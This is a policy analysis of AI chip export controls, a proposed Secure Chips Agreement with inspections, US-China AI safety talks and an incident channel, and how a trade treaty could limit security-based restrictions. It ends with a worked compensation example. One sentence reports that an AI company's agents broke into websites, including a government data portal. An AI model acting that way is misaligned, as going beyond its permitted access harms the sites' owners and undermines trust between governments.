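The first row is the most contentious. China would not accept that a danger exists just because an American official says so, and the United States would not let China decide which Chinese laboratories are civilian. Several researchers have therefore proposed letting an international body decide.

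### Chips in exchange for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most detailed exchange of this kind, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of that treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same condition to exports of AI chips.

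Suppose Brazil wanted 50,000 of the most advanced chips. To qualify, it would have to require its AI developers to notify the government before their largest training runs, protect their model weights from theft and let independent experts test their models. It would also have to record where its advanced chips were and who owned them. A basic registry for the whole system could start with reports from only six companies, among them Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

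An International AI Agency, which does not yet exist, would then begin inspections by comparing companies' published promises with what they had done. Later it could visit the largest data centres and examine chips chosen at random. Belfield wants inspectors to check the monitoring equipment for tampering without reading what the chips are computing, so that companies can keep their trade secrets.

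If the agency found Brazil compliant, the exporting countries could ship the chips. If it did not, they would withhold large quantities of leading AI chips and the equipment to make them, but Brazil could still buy other chips freely. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that fewer than one in 400,000 chips was a leading AI chip.

If Brazil later expelled the inspectors, its chip supply would stop until it let them back in. Its existing chips would keep working but fall behind newer ones within a few years. In this respect, a cut-off works better for chips than for uranium, which a country can stockpile for decades. But Brazil would keep any model it had already trained.

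The agreement would improve on the present controls for a country like Malaysia by stating what it had to do to get chips. Belfield argues that China would also gain, since the current restrictions give it no way out and the agreement would. But he expects the agency to begin with American allies only, partly because the United States and its allies worry about Chinese espionage. China and the United States might also both have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, and inspections have caused trouble before. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

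Two of Belfield's assumptions have become less plausible since September 2024. He described smuggling as relatively small and thought China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. Chinese suppliers now expect to provide most of the chips in China's AI servers. They have few to spare for export, but as their output grows, a country that failed inspection could turn to them. The agreement would then need China as a member to keep the exporters' threat to cut off chips credible.

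Chinese membership would also help with a legal problem. If exporters refused to supply a country, it could complain to the WTO, and the exporters would then need the GATT's security exception to defend their controls. That exception would cover the controls most clearly if the UN Security Council had required them, and China would veto such a requirement unless it accepted the control system.

### How the exporters could become a cartel

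A cartel is a group of suppliers that restrict sales to raise prices or keep out competitors. The members of the Secure Chips Agreement would be well placed to form one, because the countries that make the chips would also write the safeguards. Some of these countries, especially the United States, have cloud companies that compete with the data centres applying for chips.

This could happen without anyone planning it. If the agency found a real security weakness in a Brazilian data centre and required a costly new protection everywhere, Amazon and Microsoft could spread the cost over hundreds of sites, but a small Brazilian operator might have to close. A series of such standards, each sensible on its own, could leave most of the world renting computing power from a few American companies. The remote-access rule, which also has a plausible security purpose, already gives American-owned data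 centres in Malaysia easier terms than Malaysian-owned ones.

Belfield recognises that the nuclear treaty causes resentment by dividing countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. He expects similar complaints from big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Passing inspection would allow a country to buy chips, but it would not oblige anyone to sell them. On 20 November Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. If that became policy, Brazil could pass every inspection and American cloud companies still could not build there.

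The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, which a country can invoke when an exporter refuses to supply it. Without a similar right to chips, an AI treaty's safeguards would mainly protect exporters. Importers would also need a meaningful share of the votes in the agency, because they are the ones with a reason to object when a safety rule benefits American cloud companies more than it improves safety.

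### Shared controls and limits on computing

Other proposals would also limit what chip-producing countries may do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements. Three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment and one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and members would normally refuse to send chips anywhere else. Export restrictions would therefore depend on whether a data centre was monitored rather than on which country it was in.

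This is a fairer bargain than the present controls, because American companies would have to accept monitoring too. But the United States would have to give up its freedom to sell or withhold chips. Under some of these plans, it would also have to give up part of its lead, because they cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

In another version of the exchange, the seller supplies the chips but keeps some control over them. Belfield describes chips that need regular digital approval to keep working, and others that start a very large training run only if several parties approve. With the first kind, the United States could sell chips to a rival and switch them off later, so China would hardly want to depend on them. The second kind would give each party a veto. That is less threatening, but a party could use its veto to stop useful work during an unrelated dispute.

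Any of these bargains requires at least verifying where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Less intrusive methods, such as chips that report their own location or record how much computing they do, need more work. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough chips. A project that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the supply chain may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require such chips.

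Inspectors also have trouble finding undeclared data centres. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, more of the sites that could train one will be too small to spot. Governments would then have to rely more on informants and sales records, which are easier to get from countries that cooperate.

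### Have chip controls blocked cooperation on safety?

The record since 2024 does not show a simple conflict between chip controls and safety talks.

| Date | Talks on AI risk | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | China ties progress on safety to removal of the controls | In force since 2022 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | US widens the controls the next month |
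| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Kept out of the AI talks |
| November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | US issues the remote-access rule three days before the summit |

The 2024 entries show that China could demand an end to the controls and still sign a narrow agreement while they remained. By September 2026 it had apparently dropped the demand. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng left out chip controls when they discussed AI in New York on 20 September. At the summit that week, the two countries agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to set up the incident channel (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

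The channel could help even governments that distrust each other. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese power company, the US government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither side has a clear way to give the other that assurance.

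HeadTopics, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the channel was still not operational in mid-November and that the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials. The chip dispute may not explain the delay, because the agreement was less than eight weeks old and left basic questions open. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Mistrust is a more general obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) links it to the two countries' competition and to accusations of AI theft. Chip controls contribute to that mistrust, but its other causes would remain if the controls were removed.

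The Shenzhen summit is the best test so far of whether new chip controls end safety talks, because the United States tightened its controls just before it. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent had pushed for the new rule for months and then led the American side in the AI talks. China threatened countermeasures over the rule, yet after the meeting it promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). This suggests that new chip controls are not enough on their own to end safety talks.

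The results, however, were limited. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the agreement, but neither government has said what the guardrails are. Bessent announced that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. China's account said only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

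War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The agreements have no enforcement or verification, and they would not change the balance of power in AI. They probably survived the chip dispute because they require little of either country, so their survival is weak evidence that a more demanding agreement would survive too.

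The two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Cooperating on this will be harder than on the incident channel, because a government that explains how it tests for a dangerous capability may reveal what its own models can do. If China withholds its methods, it may cite the chip controls, but it would have reasons for secrecy even without those controls.

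## Drafting a treaty that restrains more

Drafting can begin once an adviser has decided which controls the treaty should leave in place. The drafting choices affect one another. For instance, governments asked to make a strict promise will insist on a wide security clause, and the wider the clause, the more the consequences of using it matter.

### Who joins

A treaty among all WTO members would protect buyers everywhere, but any member can block it. In March 2026 governments could not even agree on how to discuss reform. The US ambassador rejected the draft work plan two weeks before the Yaoundé conference, according to Reuters' *US rejects WTO reform proposal before Cameroon meeting* (2026). The Centre for European Reform (2026) judged that the conference had failed to revive the WTO as a place for deliberation. The United States also wants each country to judge its own security measures,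 while China and the African Group want stricter limits on them, according to Naidu's comparison of members' reform papers in *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

A smaller group of willing states could agree sooner. The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026) supports considering clubs whose benefits go only to participants. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) suggests "interim plurilaterals", which a group would run for perhaps five years before asking the other members to bring them into the WTO. Under one version, an agreement would enter the WTO automatically if its participants accounted for a set share of trade in the products it covers. A few exporters of AI chips might reach that share without any importing country taking part.

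India objects that such agreements fragment the WTO. They also raise a legal problem, because a club that supplied chips freely to its members would still owe other WTO members equal treatment under Article I. The most likely failure is that a country that controls a chokepoint stays out, as the United States has stayed out of the interim appeal arrangement.

Two rivals can agree fastest, and each can punish the other without outside help. But they may settle their dispute in a way that harms other countries, as the United States and Japan did in 1986. One way to reduce that danger is to start with two or three states and let others join on published terms, as the founders of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement did.

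### What it covers

A technical threshold is easy to check but soon becomes outdated. If negotiators in 2023 had promised free trade in every chip scoring up to 16,000 TPP, the US measure of computing power, the promise would have covered Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip. Nvidia's B300 scores 54,000, so the same promise would now cover only chips with less than 30 percent of the B300's power. A threshold that rises with the best chip on sale would last longer. If it were set at half the B300's score, it would be 27,000, enough to cover the H200 but not the B200. But a rising threshold would let a hostile army buy better chips every year, so a government worried about absolute capability will resist it.

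Customs officers can apply a product list without testing anything, but governments are slow to revise one. They took 19 years to expand the Information Technology Agreement, and India never joined the expansion. A list must also name rented computing and access to models, because the GATT's ban on export restrictions covers only goods.

A purpose test, such as whether a sale supplies an army, needs no updating as chips improve. But officials need evidence about each buyer, and a government can describe the danger so broadly that every buyer fails. The test probably works best with a threshold. Officials would then be allowed to examine only sales above the threshold, and to refuse only those that also fail the purpose test.

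### What the members promise

A ban on export restrictions is the strongest promise on paper. It should also cover export charges, which Article XI of the GATT does not. But a government that still wants a control will invoke the security exception.

A freeze on new measures requires governments to give up less, because they can keep the controls already in force. That also gives each government a reason to adopt controls just before signing. After signing, a government can present a new restriction as enforcement of an old one, as the United States did with its remote-access rule. A freeze therefore needs an annex with the full text of every measure it leaves in place.

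The least demanding option is to require governments to give advance notice and consult. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade already requires notice of many product regulations, and it lets a member facing an urgent security problem give notice afterwards. But governments often ignore such duties. The United States reports that, by late 2025, 113 WTO members had not filed that year's subsidy notifications. Advance notice also gives buyers time to stockpile, which may defeat the purpose of a genuine security control.

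The United States and the European Union both want notified measures to get better treatment than unnotified ones. Under the American version, a government that failed to notify a measure would first get a chance to correct the omission, and then any member harmed by the measure could respond in proportion. Fetzer and colleagues also consider transparency and reporting thresholds more realistic than wholesale reform, because the major economies will not give up their security exceptions.

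### The security clause

The United States wants WTO members to adopt an official interpretation under which a panel could only note that a government had invoked the security exception. The Lowy Institute's *US has finally paid its WTO fees. Now what?* calls this proposal problematic because the existing exception is already broad. The proposed interpretation would make any promise to supply chips optional. A treaty could limit security claims in several ways without asking trade judges to assess a military threat.

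One option is to require a government to give written reasons when it adopts a measure. *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* (Hrynkiv, 2023) proposes that a government could use the security exception only if it had notified the measure and adopted it through its own procedures for security threats. The government would not have to publish intelligence, and a panel would mainly check whether it had followed the procedure. This would prevent a government from restricting trade for another reason and citing security only after a complaint. However, officials would soon learn to give the same vague reasons every time.

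Under a narrower-means test, a measure would fail if a less restrictive one could deal with the danger. The American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 might have failed. The US defence secretary said at the time that military needs came to about 3 percent of domestic production, so protecting the whole of both industries was hard to explain on military grounds. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* argues that nobody can judge such measures without first breaking "national security" down into specific aims, because the same measure may protect a country or only its producers.

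Part of this test has precedents in existing treaties. According to Hrynkiv, the treaty of the Eurasian Economic Union and the 2009 agreement between India and South Korea both forbid security measures that are a "disguised restriction" on trade, but no tribunal has yet applied those words. WTO judges have interpreted the same phrase in the GATT's general exceptions. In a dispute over petrol standards, they faulted the United States for not trying hard enough to cooperate with the governments affected. By the same reasoning, a tribunal reviewing the remote-access rule would consider whether Washington had offered Malaysia a system of inspections before imposing licences.

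Expert review could supply knowledge that trade judges lack. Lester and Zhu (2019), in *A Proposal for “Rebalancing” to Deal with “National Security” Trade Restrictions*, propose a WTO committee on security measures. Such committees usually work by consensus, so a government could block criticism of itself. Hrynkiv would also draw on resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where a two-thirds vote is enough and no country has a veto. These resolutions could show that other governments recognise a danger, but they are unlikely to indicate whether a particular company supplies an army.

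Automatic expiry forces a government to decide again whether it needs a control. But the government can also let the control lapse and adopt another with much the same effect, as the United States did when it followed its Section 122 tariffs with tariffs under Section 301. An expiry clause should therefore count a replacement as a renewal if it covers most of the same trade.

### Paying for security measures

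"Rebalancing" lets a government restrict trade on security grounds without anyone reviewing its reasons. In return, the government must compensate its partner, usually by opening another part of its market, or accept that the partner will withdraw benefits of equal value.

The idea comes from safeguards, which are temporary import limits that protect an industry from a surge of foreign goods. Under a 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico, a government that wanted to withdraw a tariff concession had to notify and consult the other government. If the talks failed, the other government could end all or part of the agreement. Under the GATT, it could instead withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions.

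Lester and Zhu proposed extending this to security measures after the 2018 metal tariffs. Several trading partners had already retaliated without waiting for a ruling, including Canada, which put tariffs on about $12 billion of American exports. Under the proposal, a government restricting imports would name three products or services on which it was willing to negotiate compensation. If the talks failed, its partners could retaliate at once if it had concealed the measure, but would have to wait six months to a year if it had given notice.

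The United States, Mexico and Canada already have a similar rule for cultural industries. Any of them may protect its film or publishing industry, and the others may respond with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect".

The American government has supported rebalancing for security measures too. Its proposal of December 2024, which appears in IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), has four steps:

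- the injured government does not challenge the security claim;
- the restricting government does not contest the claim of harm, provided the other has not already retaliated;
- an arbitrator sets the amount;
- the injured government may withdraw tariff concessions up to that amount.

In its March 2026 paper, the Trump administration still demanded that nobody review security claims but did not mention compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the earlier offer of compensation still stands. If it does not, other governments would give up review and get nothing in return.

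Existing law is a poor substitute. An injured government can already seek compensation through a non-violation complaint, but CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing?* found that nobody had ever won one at the WTO. The complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. This would be nearly impossible to show for AI chip restrictions if the concession were negotiated today, because the United States has imposed such restrictions since 2022.

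Critics object that rebalancing would let a rich country buy its way out of its promises whenever it liked, and would make a country facing a real threat pay to defend itself. The CSIS paper warns that governments would learn it is "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Hrynkiv replies that a government's willingness to pay is imperfect evidence that it believes in the threat. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth, since a $1 billion charge would matter much less to the United States than to Malaysia. And if taxpayers pay the charge, the protected industry has no reason to object to it, whereas retaliation hurts exporters, who may then lobby against the measure.

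Hrynkiv would reduce the problem by charging only for "novel" security measures, not for those concerning war or military supply. NAFTA, the previous trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, offers a precedent for such a split because it had different security exceptions for investment, energy and other trade. But AI chips are a borderline case of military supply, so the parties would argue about how to classify them instead of about the threat.

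Compensation is also hard to arrange when trade has stopped altogether. In 1986 a GATT panel considered the American embargo on Nicaragua, which covered imports and exports, and could find no ruling that would restore the balance between the two countries.

### Continued service, safety controls and quick penalties

Customers who have built a service around a foreign model need time to replace it more than they need money. Fetzer and colleagues warn that infrastructure under foreign control lets another state interrupt service selectively. A continuity clause would require a government to let existing customers keep using their current version for a fixed period. To be acceptable, the clause would have to allow a short emergency suspension for a newly discovered danger. If the clause failed, it would probably fail gradually, because a government could let the old version run but withhold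 updates until it was useless.

A treaty should also protect safety controls that both sides have agreed on, so that neither is penalised for carrying them out. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health offers a model, since measures that conform to international standards are presumed lawful under it. An AI treaty could extend the same presumption to a country that refuses to supply a data centre that rejects agreed inspections, much as the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would. Few international standards for AI exist yet, and chip-making countries would have the most influence over them.

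Penalties need to come quickly, because a slow response makes breaking a promise more attractive. Governments can save time by fixing the amount of compensation in advance, as businesses do in contracts with "liquidated damages" clauses. They can also stop a losing government from blocking the penalty. In 2022 Brazil passed a law that lets it suspend concessions on its own if the other side appeals a panel report to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Using such a law against a country that never agreed to it may itself break WTO rules. A treaty could make the same response lawful by having both sides consent in advance.

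### A worked draft

Suppose two states, Norland and Sudland, sign such a treaty. Norland makes AI chips and develops models. Each year it sells Sudland $8 billion of chips and $2 billion of model access. Its best chip scores 60,000 TPP, so the treaty's threshold, which is half that score, is 30,000. Chips above the threshold account for $6 billion of the chip sales.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
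| Chips below the threshold | No bans, licences or charges |
| Chips above the threshold | No bans, licences or charges, except under the security clause |
| Security clause | Written reasons and 90 days' notice, or immediate action at a higher price; expiry after 12 months; nobody reviews the reasons in the first year |
| Exempt from compensation | Refusing military buyers; safety controls that both states have agreed |
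| Access to models | Existing customers keep access for 12 months; one emergency suspension a year, for up to 14 days |
| Fees for permission | No security defence; the state repays one and a half times what it collected |
| Late payment | After 30 days, the other state may collect the sum through tariffs; an arbitrator checks only the arithmetic |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

The compensation formula is:

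C = k × B × t

B is the yearly value of the trade that the measure blocks, averaged over the two years before it began, and t is the number of years it lasts. The factor k converts blocked trade into a rough estimate of loss. It is 0.25 if the state gave notice, and 0.5 if it gave none or has renewed the measure. At renewal, three experts from other countries examine whether a narrower control would be enough. If they think it would, k rises to 1, which raises the price of the measure, but they cannot strike it down.

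Norland learns that Sudland's army is buying chips through private companies, so it bans all chip sales above the threshold for security reasons. With 90 days' notice, a full year of the ban costs Norland 0.25 × $6 billion = $1.5 billion. But Sudland's buyers could use the 90 days to order at three times their usual rate and store six months' supply. If Norland fears that, it can act at once and pay $3 billion. Renewing the ban would cost another $3 billion, or $6 billion if the experts think Norland could screen buyers instead.

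The compensation and expiry clauses therefore give Norland a reason to narrow the ban but do not stop it. A government that values the military benefit at $10 billion a year will pay even the highest rate. Norland could also avoid most of the compensation by declaring nearly all of Sudland's buyers military, since it owes nothing for refusing those. The drafters could limit free refusals to, say, 10 percent of the trade, but Norland would object that military purchases can exceed that share.

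**A revenue-sharing licence.** Norland allows the sales but takes 25 percent of the price, as the United States did with the H200. If sales stay the same, it collects $1.5 billion a year. Under the rule on fees, it owes one and a half times that amount, or $2.25 billion. The penalty is larger than the fee because Sudland may not always be able to prove that a fee exists. If Sudland succeeds with probability p, the expected penalty is 1.5p times the fee, which removes the expected profit only if p is at least two-thirds.

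A determined government would disguise the fee. It could require the chips to pass through a Norlandic laboratory and charge an import duty on the way, or approve licences only for companies that promise to build factories in Norland. The clause should therefore cover any benefit on which approval depends, including any that a company calls voluntary. It would still be difficult to prove that approval depended on the benefit if officials demanded it in private.

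**A sudden model cut-off.** Norland finds that a new model can hack into power stations and orders its developer to cut off all foreign users that night. It restores access after 18 days. The emergency clause excuses the first 14 days. For the other four days, Norland owes 0.5 × $2 billion × 4/365, or about $11 million.

That is very little, which shows a weakness in the formula. A hospital that pays $50,000 a year for a model may lose far more than that when the model stops. The drafters could set a higher k for services, but the duty to restore access matters more to the hospital than compensation that goes to its government. Sudland cannot restore access itself, because the model runs on computers in Norland. Only a copy of the weights in Sudland would secure the service, and Norland would be very unlikely to hand over a model it considers dangerous.

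In any of these cases, Norland can also refuse to pay. If Sudland buys $10 billion worth of other goods from Norland each year, it would need a 30 percent duty on all of them to collect $3 billion, and a higher duty if its people bought less as a result. Sudland's buyers would bear part of the cost. Norland can also leave the treaty. If it gives notice of withdrawal and bans the chips on the same day, it owes $3 billion for the first year and nothing after that.
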